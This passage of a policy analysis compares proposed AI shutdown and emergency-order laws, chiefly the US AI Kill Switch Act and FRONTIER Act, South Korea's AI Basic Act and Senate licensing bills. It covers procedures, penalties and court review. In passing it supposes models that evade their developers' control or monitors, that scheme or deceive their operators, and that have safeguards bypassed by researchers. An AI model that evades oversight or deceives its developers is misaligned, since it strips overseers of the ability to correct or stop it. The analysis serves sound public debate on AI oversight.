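The bill doesn't mention training, whereas a full shutdown under SB 1047 included stopping it. Because the bill only gives examples of what an order "may include", the Secretary might argue that pausing the training of a successor is proportionate when the successor is likely to have the same fault. A court would probably be sceptical, since all four listed actions affect a model in use and the bill defines a covered system as one a company has already developed.

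An order to stop inference would also stop employees from using a model that the company sells. It is less clear whether an order could cover a model that the company has never released. The definition of a covered system contains only the cost test, which suggests that it could. But the definition of a covered company refers to systems that the company offers to others, which suggests that it could not.

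Unlike a withdrawal under the EU AI Act, a shutdown order would have no territorial limit, so a company that shut down its model would cut off customers in Paris and Tokyo as well as Chicago. Other governments had already noticed Washington's influence over American models. The day before Lieu introduced the bill, Reuters reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked US diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" on American technology, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

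### The calendar of an order

The bill gives a company no right to notice or a hearing before an order takes effect. The company can object only afterwards.

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| Day of the order | The order binds the company at once |
| Within 48 hours | The company may ask the Secretary to reconsider, but must obey in the meantime |
| Within 5 days of that request | The Secretary decides; if the Secretary doesn't answer, the request fails |
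| Within 60 days of the order | The company may ask the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, to review it |

A company that asked for reconsideration on the second day would therefore have an answer within a week of the order, with silence counting as a refusal. Court review is the more important check, because the official who made the order also decides whether to reconsider it. The bill doesn't seem to require a company to ask the Secretary first, so one that expected a refusal could go straight to the D.C. Circuit.

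A petition to the court would not suspend the order automatically. The company would have to ask for a stay and show, under the Supreme Court's test in *Nken v. Holder* (2009), that it would probably win and would suffer irreparable harm without a stay. Judges would also weigh the harm to others and the public interest. Lost revenue often doesn't count as irreparable, but companies usually can't recover it from the federal government, which strengthens the case for a stay. The bill doesn't exempt these orders from the Administrative Procedure Act, so judges could examine whether the Secretary had adequate evidence and reasons. The 2018 export law, by contrast, exempts most decisions made under it.

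An order would stay in force until the Secretary lifted it. The bill doesn't require the Secretary to review the order periodically or to state what the company must change. A company that spent four months retraining its model to remove the fault would miss both the 48-hour and the 60-day deadline. It could still ask the Secretary to lift the order, and perhaps sue over a refusal as a new decision, but the bill gives it no right to an answer. Italy's data protection authority gave OpenAI a list of conditions within two weeks of restricting ChatGPT, and the bill could easily have required something similar.

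The Secretary would have to report each order to Congress, with the finding behind it, the actions required and the company's name. The bill sets no deadline for the report.

### Weights, notices, inspections and penalties

As soon as practicable, a company that receives an order would also have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the records a system keeps of its own activity), notify operators and users, as far as practicable, of the order and how it might affect them, and confirm to the Secretary that it had carried out the order. Preserving the weights would let investigators study what went wrong and let the company restart the model if the Secretary agrees. It also means that the Secretary could hardly order a company to delete a model, which an early version of SB 1047 would have let judges do.

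CISA would have to verify the company's confirmation through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. It could also subpoena documents and testimony. The European Commission has no comparable power to enter a model developer's premises. The bill provides no money or staff for this work. Non-public information that companies submit would be exempt from freedom-of-information laws, so the public would learn of an order mainly from the notices to users.

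CISA could impose a penalty of up to $2 million for each day of a violation, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. The maximum would be $20 million a day for disobeying an order, or for failing to preserve weights or notify users after one. In setting the amount, CISA would have to consider the company's culpability, its record, and whether it had reported the violation voluntarily.

A penalty of $20 million a day adds up to $7.3 billion a year, far more than any state law on frontier models allows. For a company with annual turnover of $20 billion, the total would pass the EU's ceiling of 3% of turnover after 30 days. Yet the penalty might still be too low to deter the largest developers. If a model brings in $50 million a day, the company would lose more revenue by shutting it down than it would pay in penalties, though a shutdown also saves the cost of running the model. The bill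 also lets CISA refer the case to the Attorney General, who can ask a federal district court for "appropriate relief", including before a violation has happened. A company that defied the court's order would risk contempt.

One clause could weaken the penalties. A violation that results from a "technical defect" doesn't count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A shutdown switch that doesn't work is a technical defect too, though Congress presumably had late forms and faulty reports in mind. The clause makes no exception for emergency orders, so a company could argue that it had 30 days to repair the switch without penalty while the model kept running.

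### Misuse, false assurance and speed

*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, in the libertarian magazine Reason, reports concerns that the bill is a "knee-jerk reaction to a single incident", though the dates don't quite support this. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its models' role in the Hugging Face breach, and they used the breach to promote it. But the text that Lieu's office posted is dated July 13. Virtualization Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) points out that this was before Hugging Face had disclosed anything. The Anthropic episode in June more likely prompted the bill.

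The most detailed criticism in *Reason* comes from Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. He considers it "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law quickly enough to stop a cyber intrusion. This objection is fair for shutdown orders, because an intrusion can be over within hours, and the Secretary must first learn of it, consult two other officials and make a finding. Companies have 15 days to report an incident, which is too slow for an emergency. The objection applies much less to the requirement that companies have a switch, since they can use it without an order. The power to issue orders is mainly useful in slower cases, such as when a company insists that nothing is wrong or puts keeping its customers ahead of investigating.

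Thierer also expects the government to use the power "in the wrong ways", and raises free-speech concerns under the First Amendment because AI models are communications technology. *Reason* cites a 2010 proposal for an emergency "internet kill switch", which failed partly because people feared it would threaten speech and create a single point of failure. A single point of failure is less of a worry here, since each company would hold its own switch and the Secretary would only send an order. Misuse is a more serious danger. A Secretary who wanted to punish a company would need only one example of an agent that had pursued the wrong goal, and could keep the order in force indefinitely. The order could also require the company to suspend particular users for breaking its terms of service.

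Lieu replies that the alternative is worse. In June, he says, officials had "no defined risk thresholds, no graduated options". His bill defines thresholds and gives companies a more substantive court review than export law does. It doesn't repeal or limit the export powers, though, so an administration that disliked the new procedure could still send another letter like the one to Anthropic. Lieu also describes the response as "restrict first, shut down only when nothing less will do". The bill's proportionality requirement partly supports that description, but the Secretary wouldn't have to try a milder measure first.

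He compares the power with those of agencies that recall contaminated food, hazardous toys and defective cars. The comparison supports letting officials stop a dangerous product after its sale, but it gives weaker support to the Act's procedure. The Food and Drug Administration must normally give a food company the chance to recall a product voluntarily before ordering a recall, and must offer a hearing within two days of the order. The Consumer Product Safety Commission generally must offer a formal hearing before ordering a recall. Software spreads faster than toys, so a faster procedure for AI is defensible, but Congress could have paired it with an early hearing.

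Thierer argues that a legal standard becomes a "false baseline of safety". Companies meet it and stop there, he says, when they might otherwise have competed to be safer. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, replies that developers who can shut down their agents will "ship faster, deploy into higher-stakes markets" and win customers. Neither offers evidence. The stronger form of the worry is that a company could truthfully certify that it can turn off its service on an ordinary day, and the public would still know little about whether the switch would work against a model that had evaded its monitors. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligent AI, supports the bill but adds that "more work is needed".

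On competition, Thierer warns that American law doesn't govern Chinese systems. The article in *Reason* compares AI to commercial drones, and blames years of approvals and paperwork for America's lack of a drone industry. But the bill requires no approval before a release, and it applies only to companies with large revenue from AI. The possibility of an open-ended shutdown could hurt these companies more than paperwork would, because a foreign bank or ministry may hesitate to depend on a model that a US official can turn off. Since June, though, foreign customers have already had that reason to hesitate.

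Lieu and his office cite an AI Policy Institute poll in which, as they describe it, 86% of voters supported requiring companies to have a shutdown capability. That result doesn't show how many voters want Homeland Security to decide when companies use it.

### Where the bill stood in December 2026

Lieu told CNBC on August 6 that Congress had to pass the bill in 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. By mid-September, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, considered the window for any AI legislation before the November elections "essentially shut". In late November the bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and there is no sign of a vote by early December.

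The elections improved the bill's longer-term prospects. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). On November 18 House Democrats elected Lieu chair of their caucus, the party's fourth-highest post in the House, which he takes up in January. He still wanted the outgoing Congress to pass the bill, and told Bloomberg Government that "it can be done in a lame duck session". If it doesn't pass by January 3, 2027, it lapses and he will have to reintroduce it. He is also drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, which might cover models that are dangerous but haven't yet caused an incident.

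The law firm Crowell & Moring sees bipartisan interest in mandatory kill switches but thinks divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). CBS News' *GOP Rep. Fitzpatrick warns of a "very, very dangerous place"* reported on November 29 that President Trump doesn't want to put guardrails on AI. Overriding a veto of the bill would take two-thirds of both chambers, or 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate. The new Democratic majorities would need about 30 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

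## The FRONTIER Act: time-limited orders from the Commerce Department

Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA) introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, the day the AI Kill Switch Act reached the House. The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model before it has hurt anyone, even if the developer has never released it. Every order would expire unless the Secretary justified it again.

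The bill grew out of a much longer draft. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported on June 4 that Obernolte and Trahan had published a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

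Seven weeks later, the two representatives introduced only the part on frontier models, with emergency orders that appear to be new. Opinion changed, according to King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who had called the draft "net-negative as written", called the new bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced".

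### What the Secretary has to find

The Secretary must find that a developer's development, deployment or internal use of a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". In the U.S. House of Representatives text, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It must come about in one of these ways:

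- The model gives help that isn't publicly available with developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or a user.

Such a risk is imminent if it is "present or impending", so the Secretary could act on a developer's test results alone, before any harm or incident has occurred. Homeland Security couldn't do this under the AI Kill Switch Act.

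The definition may be wider than the word "imminent" suggests. Read literally, a "present" catastrophic risk is any that exists today, even if the disaster itself is years away. A developer would argue that Congress must have chosen "imminent" for a reason, and US courts sometimes interpret a definition in light of the ordinary meaning of the term it defines. A judge would probably expect some urgency. The drafters could settle the point by requiring the harm itself to be near.

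Other parts of the definition are narrower. Only property damage, not a fall in share prices, counts toward the $1 billion. A cyberattack that stopped card payments for a week might cost businesses far more than that in lost sales without clearly meeting the test. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so the Secretary couldn't suspend a model because of how the Pentagon lawfully uses it.

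Information that people can already find elsewhere doesn't count either, unless the only other source is another general-purpose model. That exception would have weakened one of Anthropic's arguments in June, when it pointed out that other models could write the same demonstration code as Fable 5. Anthropic could still have argued that minor software flaws didn't threaten $1 billion in damage.

The power would cover any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Unlike the AI Kill Switch Act, it has no revenue test, so even a new company with no customers could qualify. King would also let a model qualify by scoring high on official tests of dangerous abilities.

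### Training, internal use and partial bans

The bill expressly lets the Secretary stop a model's development, which includes training. Neither the European Commission nor Homeland Security under the AI Kill Switch Act has a clear power to do that. The Secretary could also bar a company's own staff from using a model.

An order may apply only to certain people, purposes or means of access, and it may depend on whether the developer has put specified safeguards in place. For example, the Secretary could let a company keep offering its chatbot but forbid it to sell API access until a filter blocks requests for malware. Such a condition works much like a corrective order, although the Secretary can't directly require the developer to build the filter.

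Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order also covers modified versions of the model, such as fine-tuned or compressed copies. It extends to later models trained in substantial part on the first model's weights or outputs, so a developer couldn't avoid a suspension by training a near-copy under a new name. The order binds the developer's affiliates and successors, and anyone else who knows of it and works with the developer to evade it or carry on the suspended activity. A cloud company that kept running the model for the developer would probably be in breach.

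The Secretary could stop a developer from releasing a model's weights, because making a model available for copying counts as deployment. But such an order wouldn't bind third parties who had already downloaded the weights.

### From the first day to the 135th

The Secretary would start with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination that the risk exists. Before issuing it, the Secretary must normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem and be heard. If the danger leaves no time for this, the Secretary may act at once but must explain why in writing and promptly offer the developer a chance to fix the problem.

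A final order requires a full written finding that gives the facts and reasons behind it. The Secretary may issue the order only while the provisional order is still in force, and only after deciding the developer's request for a hearing or after the deadline to request one has passed.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Secretary serves the provisional order, which binds the developer at once |
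| 3 | Last day for the Secretary to send Congress a copy |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to request an expedited hearing |
| 40 | Last day for the Secretary's decision, if the developer asked on day 10 |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

The two orders together can therefore last up to 135 days, but the total will often be shorter. A provisional order must end within seven days of the hearing decision. If the developer asks for a hearing on day 1 and the Secretary decides on day 31, the provisional order ends by day 38, and a final order issued that day would lapse on day 128. If the developer doesn't ask for a hearing, the Secretary could issue a final order soon after day 10, and it would lapse soon after day 100.

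The Secretary may renew a final order for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal requires a new finding based on current facts. The bill sets no limit on renewals, so an order could in theory last for years if the Secretary made a new finding about four times a year.

Delay would hurt the government more than the developer, because the provisional order lapses if the Secretary hasn't decided the hearing by day 45. The Secretary then can't issue a final order or a second provisional order on the same facts. This rule is fairer to developers than the AI Kill Switch Act's, which treats silence as a refusal, but a dangerous model could return to service on day 46 because a hard technical case took too long. If a developer waited until day 10 to request a hearing and the Secretary decided on the last permitted day, as little as five days could remain before the order lapsed.

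Each order must state the conditions for lifting it and describe any repair that would end the danger. The Secretary must lift the order once the developer meets those conditions or the danger has passed. If someone requests that the order be lifted, the Secretary must answer within 14 days. Commerce gave Anthropic no such conditions when it restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export law.

The bill is less strict about technical evidence. If the Secretary has published methods for judging these risks, Commerce must use them in a technical assessment before issuing a final order. But the bill doesn't require the Secretary to publish any, and without them Commerce could skip the assessment.

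### Forty-five days without a judge

At the hearing, the Secretary must give the developer all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. The bill doesn't define that standard, but in the federal rules on suspending government contractors, the same phrase means enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is much less than proof. The Secretary may choose the hearing officer, so the department that issued the order would also review it.

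No court could review or pause a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, except on a claim that the power itself is unconstitutional. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office omits this limit and mentions only that the federal district court in Washington would have exclusive jurisdiction. If a provisional order lapsed without a final order, no court could ever decide whether the Secretary had enough evidence for it. Commerce's controls on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, so a provisional order of the same length could end before any judge was able to examine it.

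The FRONTIER Act could allow immediate court review, as the AI Kill Switch Act does, without weakening a well-founded order. Judges seldom overrule officials on national security, so the restriction on review would matter most when the Secretary's evidence was weak. The argument for the restriction is that judges would have to rule on difficult technical evidence within days, and a mistaken stay could put a dangerous model back on sale.

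When a lawsuit challenges a final order, the district court must set a schedule within ten days. The order stays in force unless the court suspends it. The court may set it aside only if it is unlawful, arbitrary or an abuse of discretion. Either party may appeal within 30 days of the judgment.

Defying an order could cost up to $10 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation. That daily maximum is half the AI Kill Switch Act's. The Attorney General would have to sue to collect the penalty, but once the government proved a violation, the court would have to order compliance without the usual proof of irreparable harm. Anyone who wilfully breaks an order, or directs someone else to, could face a fine of up to $1 million and ten years in prison, which executives would probably take more seriously than the daily penalty.

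### Private assessors and the 72-hour referral

The bill doesn't let Commerce subpoena a developer's documents or inspect its premises, so most of the department's evidence would have to come from reports. Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Unlike the state laws, the bill counts the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control as an incident even if nobody is hurt.

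The largest developers must also hire an "independent verification organization", an assessor licensed by Commerce. This requirement applies to companies that have earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the past 36 months. King points out that a research company could spend far more than $10 billion while earning almost nothing, and would not be covered. He suggests covering companies that meet either condition.

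The assessor can examine the developer's unredacted records, staff and systems, including its internal use of models. At least every six months, it reports on whether the developer's safeguards are adequate. The bill defines them as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If the assessor finds that a model fails this test in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the case to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary must then consider an emergency order but can decline to issue one.

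The bill does little about a danger that is serious but not imminent. The assessor recommends corrections, and the developer must explain within 14 days what it has done or plans to do. The assessor then has a week to judge whether that is enough. A developer that ignores the 14-day deadline risks a penalty of up to $1 million a day, but one that explains why it won't follow the recommendations doesn't appear to. Commerce could demand another assessment but couldn't order the developer to make the corrections. The European Commission could request mitigation measures in such a case, once its own evaluation had raised serious concern.

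King sees the private assessors as the bill's greatest strength because Congress wouldn't have to write today's technical tests into law, and specialists could change their methods as models improve. He traces the idea to a 2023 proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark for "regulatory markets", in which licensed private regulators compete to meet goals set by the government. He expects developers to avoid slow or incompetent assessors, and expects the risk of losing a licence to deter careless work.

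A developer that chooses its own assessor may also avoid a strict one. The bill tries to prevent this by requiring Commerce to revoke an assessor's licence if models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the developer ignored the assessor's warning. But the immunity clause weakens the incentive to be strict. Victims of a catastrophe could sue an assessor only over wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. The clause doesn't clearly protect an assessor from a developer that sues over a false alarm, because it covers only losses from a catastrophe that has happened. An assessor unsure whether to raise an alarm would therefore have more reason to fear a lawsuit from the developer than from the public.

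The Secretary could issue emergency orders from the start, but the first compulsory referral might come more than 18 months after enactment. Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules for assessors, and developers would have up to a year after the first licence to hire one.

### No other federal power on the same ground

Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a developer's work on a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Any other restriction on that ground would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue to stop it. Officials couldn't rely on another statute unless it expressly referred to Section 8.

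One of the bill's main attractions for developers is that they would know which official could stop a model, and that the official would have to give them reasons, conditions for lifting the order and a hearing.

But the clause might not have prevented the order against Anthropic, because Commerce based it on the risk that foreign military intelligence might obtain the models. The clause applies if a catastrophic risk is a "substantial part" of the ground, so Anthropic could have argued that such a risk was the real reason. A court would then have had to examine the government's motives. Officials could still use export law if they described a danger as serious but short of catastrophic, so a developer might get fewer protections when its model was less dangerous.

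The drawback for the public is that nobody else could act if the Secretary of Commerce didn't. The department's job includes promoting American business, so its head may be reluctant to shut down a leading company's main product. According to Lau and colleagues, House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Secretary Lutnick's family influenced his decisions. Whatever they find, the Secretary's independence would matter more if no one else had the power to act.

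The clause also conflicts with the AI Kill Switch Act. If Congress passed both bills, Homeland Security could still respond to smaller incidents, but it might lose its power in the most serious cases unless Congress added a reference to Section 8.

### What states could no longer do

Section 9 would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the targets. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the bar covers existing laws. King describes the clause as overriding new state rules, and California could argue that SB 53, in force since January 2026, imposes nothing new. But the bar applies to enforcing such laws as well as adopting them, which suggests that Congress would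 mean to displace existing ones too.

The text is also broader than the summary suggests. The federal duties apply only to companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations, but the ban on state laws protects any company that builds an AI model. The ban's wording on incident reports isn't limited to catastrophic risks. A state therefore couldn't require a smaller developer to report the theft of its model's weights, and the federal bill wouldn't require it either.

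In return for the ban on state laws, state attorneys general who opted in could sue to make a large developer follow its own safety framework, and could seek an injunction and a penalty of up to $1 million for each day of a violation. None of the three state laws expressly provides for either remedy in such a case. However, the bill doesn't make the ban depend on the federal duties. If a court struck down the disclosure duties, for example because they compelled speech in violation of the First Amendment, the ban might survive and leave nothing in their place.

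The ban doesn't mention orders to stop a model. A state could arguably still pass a law like New York's deleted prohibition on unreasonably risky releases, and let its attorney general ask a judge to enforce it, because such a law wouldn't concern disclosure, audits or incident reports. Developers would argue that a state order conflicts with the federal system of emergency orders, and it is unclear who would win.

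At a panel in December, Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, argued for a consistent national standard, saying that conflicting state rules burden companies and may drive services out of some states. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center said Congress should match the strongest state protections instead of removing them. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, also reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines while states keep control of matters such as children's safety and fraud.

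That division is close to the one in the FRONTIER Act, although the bill would block the core of Fiefia's own proposal, which would require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. He criticised the June draft's three-year freeze on state laws, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI." The July bill's ban covers fewer subjects but has no end date.

Schruers' concern about small companies is a weak argument against the three state laws in particular, because they apply only to companies that train frontier models. Developers can object more convincingly to duplicate audits and reports, but there is already less extra work because the state laws are similar, and Congress could reduce it further by letting one report satisfy every state.

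### An office without a budget

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run most of the system. Within 180 days, this official would have to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks, set rules for licensing assessors, define which changes to a model require a new report, and set up channels for incident and risk reports. The bill creates the post in a single line of its definitions. It authorises no funding for the office, grants no special authority to hire technical experts, and lets the Under Secretary charge fees only to cover the cost of registering developers.

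The June draft gave much of this work to CAISI, Commerce's existing testing center, and would have authorised $100 million a year for it through fiscal year 2029. The July bill doesn't mention CAISI. King defends keeping measurement separate from licensing and enforcement, but he wants Congress to invest heavily in CAISI so that officials and companies can use the same trusted tests.

The Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary, whereas the President normally appoints Commerce's under secretaries with the Senate's consent. The Secretary would have to consult this official before making a finding but wouldn't need their agreement. An appointee whom the Secretary can dismiss is unlikely to do much to prevent a hasty order or a refusal to act. A lack of technical staff would make both errors more likely. Officials who can't test a model themselves would have to rely on the developer, its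 assessor or outside researchers, and would find it harder to write a finding that a court would uphold.

### Trahan's rewrite

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party and shows that the House sent the bill to its energy and science committees on the day it was introduced. There was no sign of a committee vote by early December. At the bill's launch, Trahan promised developers "a single, clear national standard", according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office.

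After the November elections, Trahan changed course. On November 19, she released a summary of a new version that would make the federal rules a minimum and override only weaker state laws. Ten days later, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that she hadn't released the full text. The new version would also require more incident reporting, as well as disclosure and audits when developers use AI systems to help build new models, according to Lau and colleagues. Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

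Obernolte said in November that Republicans still hoped to pass the summer's AI bill before the current bills lapse on January 3, 2027. It isn't clear which text he meant, since the Russian newspaper Vedomosti described provisions from the June draft, including funding for CAISI.

The rewrite makes the bill easier to pass in a Democratic House but less likely to become law. Lieu, who will join the House leadership in January, has said he would reject federal rules that prevent states from going further, according to Broadband Breakfast. But the industry and many Republicans wanted a single national standard in exchange for new duties and emergency orders. The White House also called in March for a "minimally burdensome national standard". President Trump would have little reason to sign Trahan's version without that standard, and the Democrats couldn't override a veto on their own.

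## Other laws and bills: South Korean corrective orders, American licences and bans, British data-centre shutdowns

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would have to find an imminent catastrophic risk before stopping a model. South Korea's science minister, by contrast, needs only a breach of the law to issue a corrective order. Two US Senate bills would require developers to go to the government before releasing a model, and two members of Congress want to ban the most powerful systems. A British proposal would let a minister give orders to data centres, which can turn off a model without its developer's agreement.

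### South Korea: an order to end a breach

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026, according to Kim's *South Korea enforces world's first comprehensive AI law*. Companies must tell users in advance that a service uses generative AI and label its output. They must also manage the risks of "high-impact" AI, which includes AI used to assess students in schools, according to *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, CSET's English translation of the Act.

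Article 32 requires developers of the most capable models to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, set up a system for handling safety incidents, and report to the Ministry of Science and ICT on how they have done so. The government's enforcement decree sets the compute threshold at 10^26 operations. It also sets conditions on how advanced the technology is and how serious the risks are, so a model that crosses the threshold may still fall outside Article 32.

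Under Article 40, the minister can investigate a suspected breach of the duties on labelling, high-impact AI or high-compute models, and officials can inspect the company's premises. If they confirm a breach, the minister can order the company to stop or correct it, without going to court. Because Article 40 concerns breaches, the minister probably can't stop a dangerous service that complies with every duty. Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* also describes a corrective order as one "issued for a violation", although Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) describes a wider power to suspend any service that "poses a threat to safety".

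If a developer released a model covered by Article 32 without assessing its risks, the minister could order the developer to assess them. It is less clear whether the minister could take the model offline in the meantime, because the breach is the missing assessment, not the release. If the developer had assessed the model properly and users later found a way to make it write malware, the minister would have to argue that the developer hadn't reduced the risks enough. The European Commission wouldn't have to show a breach in such a case.

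A company that ignores an order faces a fine of up to KRW 30 million, about $20,000. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in that much in about half a minute. Chambers lists only two other grounds for a fine: failing to give users advance notice and, for large foreign companies, failing to appoint a local representative. A developer that skips its risk assessment is therefore fined only if it also ignores a later order. The law firm Shin & Kim describes the same sequence, an order and then a fine, for missing labels.

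Korea's ministry can reach foreign companies, though it can't hold up a developer's next model the way China's regulator can through filing. According to Cooley, a foreign company without a Korean office must appoint a representative if it has total revenue above KRW 1 trillion, AI revenue above KRW 10 billion, or more than a million daily users in Korea. The International Trade Administration, a US government agency, says a company may also need one after a fine for ignoring an order. The representative answers the ministry's inquiries, giving officials a contact that Italy's regulator lacked when it acted against DeepSeek.

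Even the small fine is on hold. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion* reports that in September 2025 the ministry announced a guidance period before it would impose fines, along with a policy of "minimum necessary regulation". The ministry later said the period would last at least a year, so fines are unlikely before late January 2027. Until then, a company that ignores an order faces little penalty. There is no sign that the ministry has issued an order against a frontier developer.

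Startups were still worried about the investigations, and one representative told The Asia Business Daily that answering a malicious complaint could "destroy a startup in an instant" (*Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act*). By the end of March 2026, the ministry had opened an early review of the Act (Lee, 2026, *South Korea opens formal review channel for AI Basic Act changes*).

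The review could address a complaint from the technology think tank ITIF, whose *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) criticises the compute threshold as blunt and the Act as relying on "process-heavy reporting rather than performance-based oversight". This reliance also limits the minister's orders, because the natural response to a breach of a procedural duty is to order the developer to complete the procedure. A duty not to release a model that fails a specified test would give the minister a much better basis for taking the model offline.

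### American bills that would make developers ask first

The American proposal closest to a licence is S. 5616, the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024). Senator Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, introduced it that December with another Republican, two Democrats and an independent. It would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department under a new Under Secretary. For models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the process had four steps:

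1. The developer would test the model with an evaluation designed by the office. It would measure whether the model made it easier to create a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber threat than it would be without the model.
2. The developer would send the Under Secretary the results and notice of its plan to release the model.
3. The Under Secretary could open a review and would have 90 days to finish it.
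4. If the review found "insufficiently mitigated" risks of these kinds to national security, the Under Secretary could prohibit the release. The developer would have to hear of this within five days of the review's end and receive an explanation.

The Under Secretary would not have had to show that a disaster was imminent or estimate how many people it might kill. A developer could have asked for a second review after fixing the problem, or appealed to the Secretary of Commerce, and either could have taken another 90 days. The bill had no provision on court review, but a developer could probably have sued under the Administrative Procedure Act. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model risked up to ten years in prison. The Under Secretary could also have fined a company up to $1 million a day for breaking any of the bill's rules.

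Strictly, the bill would have created a veto rather than a licence, because it didn't expressly require developers to wait for the review to end before releasing a model. A developer could have released a model the day after giving notice, unless the Secretary had used a power in the bill to set timelines. Because the bill's definition of "deploy" includes providing access, a later prohibition could still have stopped a hosted service, but it couldn't have stopped people from using weights they had already downloaded.

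The Under Secretary would also have had only one chance to examine each model, because the developer's notice before release started the review and nothing in the bill clearly let the office reopen it afterwards. With Anthropic's Fable 5, for example, the office might well have cleared the model before launch and then had no power to act when Amazon's researchers bypassed the model's safeguards.

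The review would not have covered a model that stayed inside the company. The office also couldn't have required tests for anything beyond the five listed threats, so a model could have passed even if it deceived its own developer. But the bill would have authorised $50 million for the office and let it hire up to 50 people outside the usual civil-service rules. S. 5616 lapsed two weeks after its introduction, when that Congress ended.

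U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed a weaker condition on September 29, 2025. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would bar anyone from releasing a model trained with more than 10^26 operations without taking part in a Department of Energy testing program. Developers would have to supply whatever the program needed on request, including code, training data and model weights. Releasing a model without taking part, or withholding material, would carry a penalty of at least $1 million a day, with no maximum.

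The program's staff would test the model for risks such as loss of control, use as a weapon by a foreign adversary, and "scheming behavior", meaning that a system deceives its designers or operators, and then give the developer a report. The program would have no pass mark. The developer could release the model immediately even if it did badly on every test, because the bill bars only releases by companies that haven't cooperated.

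The Energy Secretary could still delay a release by asking for more material, since a developer that hasn't answered a request isn't in compliance. The bill also sets no deadline for finishing the tests. For this reason, Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) calls the arrangement a "de facto regulatory scheme", although the bill gives the department no formal oversight power. The *Review* predicts that the arrangement would turn into active regulation. The bill would require the Secretary to recommend permanent rules to Congress within 360 days, including licensing requirements. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

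The program could demand information about a model still in training, because the bill's definition of a developer includes anyone who has taken steps to start a training run, but it could not stop the run. Like the House bills, this bill will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

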